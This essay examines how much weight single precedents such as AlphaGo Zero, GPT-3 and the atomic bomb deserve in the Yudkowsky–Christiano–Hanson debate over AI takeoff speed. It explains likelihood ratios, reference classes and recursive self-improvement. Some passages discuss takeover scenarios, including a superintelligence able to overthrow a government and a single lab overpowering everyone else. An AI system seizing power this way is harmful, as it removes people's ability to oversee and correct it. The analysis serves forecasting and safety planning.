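# How much weight single anomalous precedents deserve in arguments about AI takeoff speed

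## Takeoff speed and the argument from a single precedent

AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long that period will last and how much warning will come before it. In a *fast* takeoff, the change is sudden, with little sign of it in earlier AI systems or in the economy. In a *slow* takeoff, the change is continuous, though it may still be quick by historical standards. Nobody has watched an AI takeoff from beginning to end, so people argue from other evidence, very often from one striking event such as the atomic bomb or the evolution of humans from apes. A *single precedent* is one past event used as evidence in this way. How much weight it deserves is a question about evidence as much as about AI.

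### Measuring the speed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed as the time it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people in nearly every field. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists his categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

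In 2018, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, proposed a test based on economic output instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) gives the current doubling time as about 25 years, which means growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So even Christiano's slow takeoff includes several years of faster growth than the world economy has ever had. A five-year takeoff in which output doubles over the first four years is slow by his test and moderate by Bostrom's.

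The two measures can disagree more seriously than that. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that capabilities could rise rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys them, in which case the takeoff would be over by Bostrom's measure while output had barely grown. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes the opposite problem, that AI can improve gradually and still fail Christiano's test for slowness. Suppose the AI-driven part of the economy starts at a thousandth the size of everything else and quadruples every year, while everything else grows at 3%. The first one-year doubling of total output begins after about four and a half years, and in the four years before that the total grows by only about two-thirds. This is a fast takeoff by the output test, even though the AI-driven part grew steadily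 throughout.

### Recursive self-improvement and the stakes

Many arguments for a fast takeoff rest on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones still. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly, to cover cases where humans still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and loops whose gains soon fade. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Whether it would follow depends on how strong the loop is. *Superintelligence 6* gives an example: if Google made its search 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive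 hardly any sooner. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the loop accelerates by itself only if a 1% rise in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1%, with outside inputs such as human labour and computing power held constant. They calculated that meeting this condition would require a one-point rise on a general index of AI capability to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and roughly estimated the actual figure at 9% and rising.

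That was in September 2026. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Largely on this basis, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. AI is already speeding up AI research, but these are forecasts of a takeoff that nobody has observed to completion. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on takeoff either, because it would be a one-time event, as Sarma and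 colleagues say of human-level AI.

Takeoff speed matters for preparation because it determines how much people can learn along the way. In a slow takeoff, Alexander explains, they can test systems slightly below human level and involve governments. The outcome then depends on many companies and states, and no single one controls it. In a fast takeoff, safety methods have to be ready before the dangerous system exists, and whoever builds that system first may decide what happens next. People who expect a fast takeoff should therefore do more technical safety work in advance, while those who expect a slow one should work more on the capacity to steer governments and companies. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, thinks this parameter lies behind most of the remaining disagreement about AI risk. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology,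 the leading country can probably impose its will on the rest. She suspects that most sceptics about the risk expect no takeoff at all. Given the uncertainty, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, asks for plans that work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027.

### The disputants

The best-known debate on the subject took place on a blog in 2008, between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Hanson expected AI to arrive the way industry did, through many inventions by many people over decades or longer. Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting. Christiano later took over the gradualist side, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance when Alexander wrote. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that by November 2026 Christiano saw the same odds of a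 superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. That forecast is about when superintelligence will arrive, so it is compatible with the view that progress is continuous.

Christiano mainly argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that will already have changed the world. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their exchange, Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors but denies that one with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He offers Bitcoin as a counterexample, suggesting that no cryptocurrency a year earlier had all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

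Bitcoin is one of several examples Yudkowsky likes to use. Alexander also lists nuclear weapons, humans and chimpanzees, the Wright brothers, and two DeepMind AI systems, the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold. For Christiano, he lists the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, chess engines, computers, ships and world output. People in this debate call the exchange of such examples "reference class tennis". In Alexander's parody, one player argues that AI will be slow because a computer's case makes it like a turtle, and the other argues that it will be fast because it is dangerous, like a tiger.

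### The form of the argument

The turtle is silly, but it has the same structure as the serious cases:

1. A past event was sudden.
2. AI resembles that event in some respect.
3. That respect caused the suddenness.
4. So AI takeoff will be sudden.

People who argue this way often don't state the causal step, even though their conclusion depends mostly on it. But any of the four steps can fail.

How sudden a change is depends on what one measures. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper, and the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes, though the growth rate is the same in both. Yudkowsky grants that AlphaGo contained little new technology, but counts it as a jump because of its effect on the trend in Go performance.

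It is easy to find past inventions that AI resembles. AI is like the computer, which needed decades of piecemeal work before it was much use, and also like the atomic bomb, which destroyed a city on the first day it was used in war. Both comparisons are correct, but they suggest opposite conclusions about takeoff speed. A resemblance helps predict takeoff speed only if AI shares the features that made the earlier change fast or slow.

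*N-of-one evidence*, meaning a single observed case of its kind, makes it hard to establish why a change was sudden, because nobody can remove the supposed cause and see whether the suddenness goes too. Christiano, for example, agrees that humans pulled away from chimpanzees abruptly, but he attributes this to evolution not selecting for science or technology, whereas AI developers constantly select for usefulness. He adds that the more plausible this explanation was to begin with, the less we can learn from the case about intelligence in general.

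Even if we have correctly identified what caused the precedent, AI may not follow the same course, because it may have some other feature that the precedent lacked. For example, a shortage of computing power or data, two of the bottlenecks that Cunningham and colleagues model, can restrain a feedback loop that would otherwise run away. A jump in one quantity also need not produce a jump in another. Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep AI's early effects out of the economic output figures right up to the end, so on his view smooth economic growth is weak evidence that the technology is advancing smoothly.

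The same objections apply to gradualists, whose argument has the same form. They reason that the Industrial Revolution was gradual because it was an economic transformation made of many separate inventions, and that AI will be gradual because it is the same kind of transformation. Here too the measure matters, since national output adds up thousands of activities and can hide a jump in any one of them. The causal step is just as doubtful. Yudkowsky's favourite target is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he takes to happen every eighteen months. Human engineers did the thinking behind those doublings. Minds running a million times faster would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, and the old trend gives no reason to suppose that their next doubling would still take eighteen months. As Alexander notes, other inputs would then limit the pace,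 but that is a different argument from the claim that progress has always been smooth.

### What one case is worth

A precedent that cannot prove a conclusion may still be evidence for it, and reference classes and base rates are standard tools for estimating how strong that evidence is. A *reference class is* the set of past events to which someone compares a future event. The *base rate* is how often something happens across that whole set, including the cases nobody remembers. If the class holds 100 technologies and five of them jumped far ahead of their trends, the base rate of jumps is 5%, however famous the five are. AI belongs to many classes at once (inventions, software, economic transitions), each with its own base rate, so people who disagree can each choose a class that supports their view. Someone who relies on a single precedent has in effect chosen a class with one member,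 where the base rate can only be 0% or 100%.

The *likelihood ratio*, or Bayes factor, is how probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. The rule for using it is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4 on a fast takeoff against a slow one, a probability of 20%. She then learns of a case that she would have expected to find with probability 60% if takeoff will be fast and 30% if it will be slow. The likelihood ratio is 2, so her odds double to 1 to 2 and her probability of a fast takeoff rises to 33%. She still thinks a slow takeoff is twice as likely. A likelihood ratio of 4 would have brought her to even odds.

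If the case is equally probable on both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds should not change. This can easily happen with famous jumps. A gradualist may well believe that a few technologies in history leapt ahead of their trends, and so has no reason to be surprised by one example, especially if someone searched for it.

### Three uses of a case

The weight a single case deserves also depends on the claim it is used to support. One case is enough to show that something is possible. Yudkowsky uses human evolution this way, arguing that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design must be able to produce a far more general mind because it did so once. One case can also refute a claim that something never happens, but Christiano never made that claim about fast takeoff. He gave it a one-third probability, so proof that a jump is possible adds nothing to what he already believed.

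Estimating *how often* something happens requires many cases, gathered without regard to how they turned out. Christiano's view that technologies usually improve gradually is a claim about frequency, so neither the steady progress of chess engines nor the jump of AlphaGo can settle it alone. When a speaker uses a precedent to show that a jump can happen, the audience can easily conclude that one probably will.

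A case can also *illustrate a mechanism*. Yudkowsky remarks that an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, the same Chicago squash court held a pile that was almost critical. The builders changed the pile in small steps, and its behaviour changed in kind. The example shows what a threshold is and how smooth inputs can produce an abrupt result, but it is not evidence that AI has such a threshold. Establishing that requires studying AI, for instance by measuring how much each gain in capability speeds up the research that produces the next.

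## AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. There are far too many possible continuations for a program to search them all, and AI researchers long treated the game as a grand challenge. Between October 2015 and October 2017, programs from DeepMind, Google's AI company, went from beating the European champion to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky treats this as evidence for a fast takeoff. Unlike most precedents in the debate, it comes from AI itself. We can also check how sudden the change was, because people had rated Go programs for decades.

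### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

The first version of AlphaGo learned from human experts' games and then from games against itself. It beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017, and in May AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world.

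AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. It started from random play and had no information about Go except the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after 36 hours of self-play it overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After three days it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

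DeepMind also rated the versions against each other on the *Elo* scale, where the difference between two players' ratings determines the share of games each is expected to win. A player rated 200 points higher should win about 75% of the time.

| Version | Result | Chips used while playing | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs (graphics processors) | 3,144 |
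| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs (Google's AI chips) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat professionals 60–0, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Beat Master 89–11, October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search program that looks ahead. It learns by repeating a loop:

1. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. At the start these are random guesses.
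2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that have turned out well in earlier simulations, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. The more often it visits a move, the more likely it is to play it.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends. It stores each position together with the search's move probabilities and the eventual winner.
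4. Training adjusts the network so that its own move probabilities get closer to the search's, and its estimate of the winner gets closer to the real result.
5. The adjusted network guides the next round of searches.

In symbols, suppose the network gives move probabilities *p* and a value *v*, the search gives probabilities *π*, and the result is *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

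(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty that keeps the network from fitting its data too closely. The loop works because a network with search usually plays better than the same network without it, so there is nearly always a stronger player to imitate. After 40 days the network alone had a rating of 3,055, and with search it had 5,185.

Each round of training improves AlphaGo Zero's play by only a small amount (Silver and Hassabis 2017). The "three days" of training are wall-clock time. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in that time, at about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts 200 moves, playing them one after another would take more than twelve years, so DeepMind must have run something like 1,500 games at once.

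### Yudkowsky's argument

Later that month, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that the result favoured his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. ("Foom" is a nickname for a very fast takeoff.) As he understood Hanson, an AI system's *architecture*, or basic design, mattered less than the knowledge and specialised components that people build up over time. Any newcomer would need these too, which would stop a single system from getting far ahead. But AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge.

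DeepMind's own experiments support Yudkowsky on architecture. Switching to a more modern network added over 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added around another 600. The evidence that human knowledge held the program back is weaker. AlphaGo Master had the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but also used human games and hand-designed features, and it was already 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero added only 327 more, so most of the gain came before DeepMind dropped the human data. Still, Yudkowsky only needs the human knowledge to be dispensable, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed Master without it.

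Yudkowsky also pointed out that one lab had pulled ahead. Hanson expected many companies to develop components and sell them to each other, so that no lab could get far ahead of the rest. AlphaGo Zero was too simple to need such a market. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build it, the reason was either that Google had chips others could not get or that DeepMind was unusually skilled at making existing ideas work.

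In two years, computer Go went from programs that had never come close to beating a professional to programs too strong for matches against humans to be interesting. Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff had rested mostly on recursive self-improvement, but Go programs improved very fast without it. AlphaGo Zero got better at Go using a learning procedure that people at DeepMind designed and that it never changed.

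Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate all the experience it needs. He answered that humans had the same closed system and still took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. He agreed that AlphaGo is not a general intelligence. But if even a general AI would improve slowly and depend on a large market for its parts, he would expect a narrow AI to do the same.

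Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against AlphaGo, because it improved faster than even he expected. The result may still favour his side over Hanson's, but nobody can work out the likelihood ratio, because neither side wrote down a probability in advance.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. AI had often made quick progress in narrow domains, he wrote, but its average progress across all domains had been slow, and at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. That estimate now looks far too long, given what general-purpose models can now do, but his argument about AlphaGo Zero doesn't depend on it.

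Hanson pointed out that computer science already has many simple, general tools that outperform people. Programs sort lists better than any human, and linear regression finds patterns no human could find by eye. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive addition to these tools. But he argued that programmers solve most real problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and that in those large systems the mass of detail matters more than the architecture. He had never claimed that people had already found all the simple tools, so he learned little from the discovery of one more. When a reader said that he was treating the case as almost no evidence, he described it as the difference between knowing of N such tools and knowing of N+1.

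He accepted that a team might gain an enormous advantage by finding the last simple tool needed to do nearly everything. He didn't believe simple tools would ever be enough, but he conceded that neither view was easy to refute. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of the most capable broad systems, of which the human brain is the main example so far.

Readers of this exchange disagreed about whether to treat AlphaGo Zero as a single data point. One said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI systems kept gaining ability over many years without becoming more complex. He thought AlphaGo Zero might belong to such a trend, but "as a single data point it really doesn't say much". Another reader counted it as the third or fourth data point, because the same techniques had already transformed image recognition and the playing of Atari video games. The first reader replied that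 we would also see these successes if a technology had just become practical and people were trying its easiest applications first.

Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reported another result. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a more general version of the method, reached superhuman play in several board games within 24 hours. These games have exact rules, a clear winner and no hidden information, unlike most tasks in the economy.

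I would not count these successes as independent data points, because image recognition, Atari and Go all improved for much the same reason: researchers had learned to train deep neural networks with far more computing power. Together they are good evidence that this technique is widely useful, but much weaker evidence about how often a new technique produces a leap.

### Was it a jump?

Computer Go improved slowly over the long run. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from surpassing human beginners, by 1987, to surpassing the best humans, in 2017.

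Yudkowsky's two years come at the very end of that period, when even steady progress changes results quickly. Christiano put the old rate of improvement at about 200 Elo points a year. At that rate, a program would go from winning 25% of its games against a particular champion to winning 75% in two years. Some of the apparent suddenness therefore comes from looking at who wins rather than at the ratings.

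But AlphaGo exceeded the old rate of progress, and in a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated by how much. Go players measure handicaps in *stones*, and by his account programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones better than the best programs of 2012, and extra hardware explained one of those stones, so that win was roughly on trend. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 programs. That was 16 years of progress at the old rate, and it had taken five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano subtracted some years for hardware and for the way self-play exaggerates differences between strong programs, but his best guess was still about ten years, up from five or six at the start of the conversation.

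Yudkowsky worried that someone had chosen stones as the unit in hindsight to make the trend look smooth. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that he was only using stones as a unit of Elo.

A *discontinuity* here means a single step that puts a measured trend many years ahead of its past course. AlphaGo is a borderline case. Its rating rose by 2,041 points in the two years from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero, about five times the earlier rate, but the gain was spread over several versions. The largest step, from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master, equalled five to six years of progress at the earlier rate.

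People also called AlphaGo a decade early because experts had predicted a longer wait, but this is a weaker reason. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had expected a victory like this to take another ten years or more. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, examined such claims in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, a 2016 essay written after the Fan Hui match, and knew of no careful survey of expert opinion. Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, had told him in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in playing strength and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was one year off.

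Brundage also argued that the old trend was the wrong baseline because it came from small teams with modest hardware. Faster progress was predictable once a large company put more people, data and chips into the problem. AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of the old trend, but he could not tell whether it was ahead of a trend adjusted for effort, because nobody had modelled one.

The difference in hardware was large. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots public matches between humans and leading programs. At an event in November 2014, programs ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs in its match eleven months later. The improvement between those two points therefore reflects more hardware as well as better software.

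This adjustment works well for the program Brundage was writing about but less well for AlphaGo Zero, which played on four TPUs and was far stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which used 48. If hardware explains that later progress, it must be the hardware used in training.

### An outlier in training compute

Training AlphaGo Zero took an exceptional amount of computing power for 2017, most of it used to simulate games. The system seemed to need much less because it played on four chips. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used so much more training compute than other systems of their time that they make it harder to fit a trend to the data.

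*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) shows that how much AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero distort the trend depends on the method. Adding them to a regression on all the models leaves the median slope unchanged but makes the estimate much noisier. The slope does change if the regression uses only record-setting models, meaning those that took more compute to train than any model before them. Record compute then doubles about once a year between 2015 and 2022 with the two programs included, and noticeably faster without them, at about the pace of 2010 to 2015. Two very high points early in a period flatten the fitted line, especially when there are few other points.

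Epoch AI, a research group, leaves both programs out of its estimate of compute growth in leading models because they "single-handedly warp the trend". With them included, the best fit shows compute growing faster before their release, after which growth slows abruptly to 3.3 times a year. Epoch justifies the exclusion by arguing that game-playing systems that generate their own data are not typical of modern machine learning.

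Excluding AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero makes sense for forecasting the compute behind ordinary models, but not for judging whether one company can suddenly spend far more than everyone else. These two programs are the best evidence that it can. They also suggest that some of the leap in Go came from a sudden increase in spending. Nobody has worked out how much, so Christiano's ten-year figure measures how far Go strength ran ahead of trend but doesn't show how much of that was due to better ideas.

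### The contrast with chess

Chess programs improved much more evenly than Go programs. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the best program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump above trend, in 2008, equalled four years of progress at the previous rate. Part of that jump came from faster computers, which the list's organisers introduced at the same time as a strong new program, Rybka 3. Deep Blue's famous defeat of the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 came during the steady rise in ratings.

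Someone could object that the steadiness depends on the scale. In *Singularity Skepticism 3*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, Ed Felten explains that changing the units can turn any straight line into an exponential curve. He defends Elo as the natural scale for chess because chess officials adopted it long before this debate. Measuring a jump in years of past progress mostly avoids the problem, because the number of years stays the same if one converts both the trend line and the data to the new scale.

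Felten's figures also allow a rough comparison with chess. Chess programs had been gaining about 50 points a year. Stockfish, the best conventional program on his graph, stood at around 3,400, and he thought AlphaZero might be around 3,500. So the approach that put Go about ten years ahead put chess about two years ahead. However, chess had less room for improvement. Felten cites research suggesting that perfect play would rate only about 3,600.

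### The thin-funding reply

Christiano attributes the difference to how much effort each game had received. A serious effort can make a big jump on a problem few people have worked on, because easy improvements remain. When many people are working on it, they find each improvement soon after it becomes possible, so progress is smooth. Go had little funding before DeepMind arrived, while programmers had competed over chess for decades. Since companies now invest heavily in AI, Christiano expects fewer jumps like AlphaGo's. He concedes that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI's ability to improve AI grew the way AlphaZero did.

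This reply is weak because a defender of the theory can decide after the fact which fields were "thinly funded". One critic asked where the boundaries of a field lie. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on flight if we include balloons and airships. Suppose a small team invents Technology X and a fast takeoff follows. A defender could then say that AI was a crowded field but Technology X was not, so the takeoff would not count against the theory, even though the theory implied that it was unlikely.

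Christiano answered that the same could be said of solar panels, rockets or semiconductors, so if small teams with a Technology X often caused abrupt progress, the history of those industries should show it. He thinks a new technology usually starts out worse than the one it replaces, and that in an important field people notice it and invest in it before it catches up. Outsiders can then track the progress of both technologies and get some warning of when the new one will overtake the old. The critic agreed that a new idea often needs years of work, but doubted that dangerous AI would have to become a commercial product first.

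The claim doesn't depend on hindsight, at least for Go. computer-go.info describes early programs as the work of a few amateurs and dates large corporate spending on Go to about 2016, and the laptops of 2014 came before anyone knew the result. Applying the explanation to AI takeoff is harder, because someone would have to say in advance which part of AI counts as the field and how much investment makes it crowded. Christiano and Yudkowsky haven't settled that. Yudkowsky maintains that AlphaGo should have surprised Christiano, who says it didn't and complains that neither of them had made predictions to check. They eventually found one forecast to bet on, about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

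### Barnett and Gwern on GPT-3

A similar dispute arose over GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* identifies the main speakers as Matthew Barnett and the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Barnett plotted the *perplexity* of successive language models on a standard collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend, which Barnett did not find very impressive.

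Gwern replied that GPT-3 mattered because it showed that the benefits of larger models had not run out, contrary to what many people had expected, and that its perplexity was irrelevant. In his view, a long trend is a series of S-shaped curves, each belonging to one technique that takes off and then levels out, and the trend stops if nobody finds the next technique. He gave the example of Go, where the search methods that came before AlphaGo had stalled and in 2021 still couldn't beat human champions without neural networks. Drawing one line through the periods before and after AlphaGo hides the fact that somebody had to invent a new technique.

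He also argued that the smooth line was useless for predicting what people wanted to know. GPT-3 could do things its predecessor could not, such as learning a new task from a few examples, and no one had been able to predict from the perplexity graph when this would happen. Barnett admitted that he knew of no such prediction, but he found it a bit suspicious that the supposedly discontinuous quantity was always hard to measure. He pointed to a Google study in which human ratings of a chatbot's answers rose almost linearly as perplexity fell, and asked Gwern's side to name a measurable ability that would jump.

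Barnett was right about the trend in perplexity, but that trend gave little warning of particular abilities, as Gwern argued. Gwern's point matters more to anyone who hopes that a slow takeoff will leave time to prepare, because a smooth curve gives no warning unless someone knows which point on it is dangerous. But that point doesn't show that the abilities themselves jumped, since hardly anyone had been measuring them beforehand. Gwern granted that Go is different because its Elo ratings measure exactly what people care about.

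GPT-3 also bears on the older argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson. It handled many kinds of task with one fairly simple architecture, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, it learned to do this from an enormous amount of human writing, and Hanson had said that accumulated human knowledge would matter.

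## Nuclear weapons and the survey of other technological jumps

In July 1945 the United States tested an explosive thousands of times as powerful, for its weight, as any before it. Within a month, atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. Yudkowsky offers the atomic bomb as a precedent for a fast AI takeoff, and his opponents agree that it was an abrupt jump. The two sides disagree about how unusual the jump was and whether AI shares whatever made it abrupt. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years searching the history of technology for similar jumps.

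### Power per kilogram and power per dollar

An explosive's *relative effectiveness* is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of that explosive. Over about a thousand years, from gunpowder to the best chemical explosives of the early 1940s, this figure rose from about 0.5 to about 2. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, had a figure of about 4,500, even counting the weight of the parts that didn't explode.

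AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* converts this step into years of past progress. In rounded numbers, the rise from 0.5 to 2 was two doublings, or one every 500 to 600 years. The jump from 2 to 4,500 was about eleven more, which would have taken some 6,000 years at the old rate. With more exact data, AI Impacts gets roughly 7,000 years. Other ways of extending the old trend, such as drawing a straight line or ignoring gunpowder, still give more than 3,000.

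The same page also compares what explosives cost, and here the jump disappears:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, production only | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, with development costs shared among the nine built by 1946 | $111,000 |
| US nuclear weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

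These figures are rough. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive material, while the prices for atomic bombs cover the whole weapon, so the table makes the older explosives look cheaper by comparison than they were. AI Impacts also had no long price series to extrapolate from, so it could not measure a jump in the usual way. It concluded only that the first atomic bombs may not have delivered more explosive power per dollar than TNT, though later nuclear weapons delivered much more.

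Christiano did a similar calculation in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, using deaths instead of tons. He estimated that, with all development costs included, the wartime bombs killed people about as cheaply as firebombing did. By 1950, when the United States had more than 100 bombs, they were about ten times cheaper. By his account, the weapon took four years to build and about four more to clearly overtake conventional explosives. That is very fast for a heavy industry, but less abrupt than a single jump equal to 7,000 years of progress.

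One reader objected that cost was the wrong measure and proposed using the time it takes to destroy a target instead. By that measure the atomic bomb was still a jump, because conventional bombers needed a whole campaign to destroy a city, while an atomic bomb needed one successful flight. Other readers answered that the early bombs had to be carried by slow bombers, many of which fighters could have shot down. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, until August 1949, and did not use the bomb to subdue the Soviet Union. Whether it could have done so is still disputed.

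Anyone who says that the bomb was or wasn't a jump has to say by what measure, and the right measure depends on the question. Someone who fears that one laboratory will suddenly overpower everyone else should look at what the best AI system can do, which is more like explosive power per bomb. The cost of getting a task done is the right measure for predicting how fast AI will spread through the economy.

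AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* also gives a theoretical reason to expect costs to change smoothly. If every possible project gets a little cheaper each year, a project that is a bargain this year was already a good deal last year, so somebody would have done it then. A new technology could therefore be suddenly powerful only if it was also very expensive. The atomic bomb was both, but its history doesn't match the theory. Nobody had considered building one earlier and decided to wait for a lower price. A few years before the first bomb, most physicists didn't think it was possible, and once governments took the idea seriously, they judged it worth a noticeable share of national income. The rough match in cost between atomic bombs and TNT may be a coincidence.

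### The energy gap

*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) starts from the physics to explain why the first atomic bomb was much stronger than TNT instead of slightly stronger. TNT stores 4.6 megajoules of energy per kilogram, and compressed hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel in Grace's table, stores 142. Nothing falls between hydrogen and the poorest nuclear material in the table, which stores about 580,000. Uranium stores about 80 million.

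Uranium holds about 17 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. Fat Man's plutonium held a similar amount, yet the bomb released only 4,500 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. It was very inefficient compared with what physics allows, but even a bomb a thousand times less efficient would have released more energy per kilogram than any chemical explosive.

Grace uses jet-powered cars to show that a large gap doesn't guarantee a sudden jump. Jet engines can push a car much faster than piston engines can, but the first jet cars to take the speed record were only a little faster than their rivals. They then improved quickly. The first nuclear weapons could also have started out weak, except that a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, the *critical mass*, below which there is no nuclear explosion. Grace concluded that there was never going to be a nuclear weapon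 only slightly better than TNT.

A reader replied that weak nuclear weapons exist. The American Davy Crockett had the force of only about 10 tons of TNT, and a bomb made from low-grade plutonium can blow itself apart before releasing much energy. But as another reader pointed out, a small explosion can still be enormous for the bomb's weight, and the 7,000-year figure is about explosive power relative to weight. AI Impacts' later page on explosives attributes the jump to the energy gap rather than the chain reaction.

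This explanation makes the bomb weaker evidence about AI. Christiano thinks the case for expecting a jump was much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology, because physics allows only a few energy sources, with a huge gap in the middle. His view that technologies usually improve gradually makes no strong prediction about such a case. If gradualists and their opponents would both have expected the bomb to be abrupt, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and its abruptness should hardly change anyone's estimate of AI takeoff speed.

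To apply the nuclear precedent to AI, someone would have to show that intelligence has a similar gap, with nothing useful between a weak system and an overwhelming one. AI systems so far have come in many grades between useless and excellent. This is evidence against a gap in the range developers have already covered, but it doesn't rule one out at higher levels of capability.

### Criticality

Yudkowsky also uses nuclear physics for a different purpose, as a model of how self-improvement could suddenly take off. A chain reaction depends on its *multiplication factor*, *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If there are N fissions to begin with, then after *n* generations there are

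N × kⁿ

Suppose a chain reaction starts with 1,000 fissions, and each fission causes k more on average. If k is 0.999, the reaction has died out after 10,000 generations. If k is 1.001, there are by then about 22 million fissions per generation, and the number is still growing. At exactly 1, the reaction is *critical* and holds steady. A 0.2% change in k, which the builders control, can therefore determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away.

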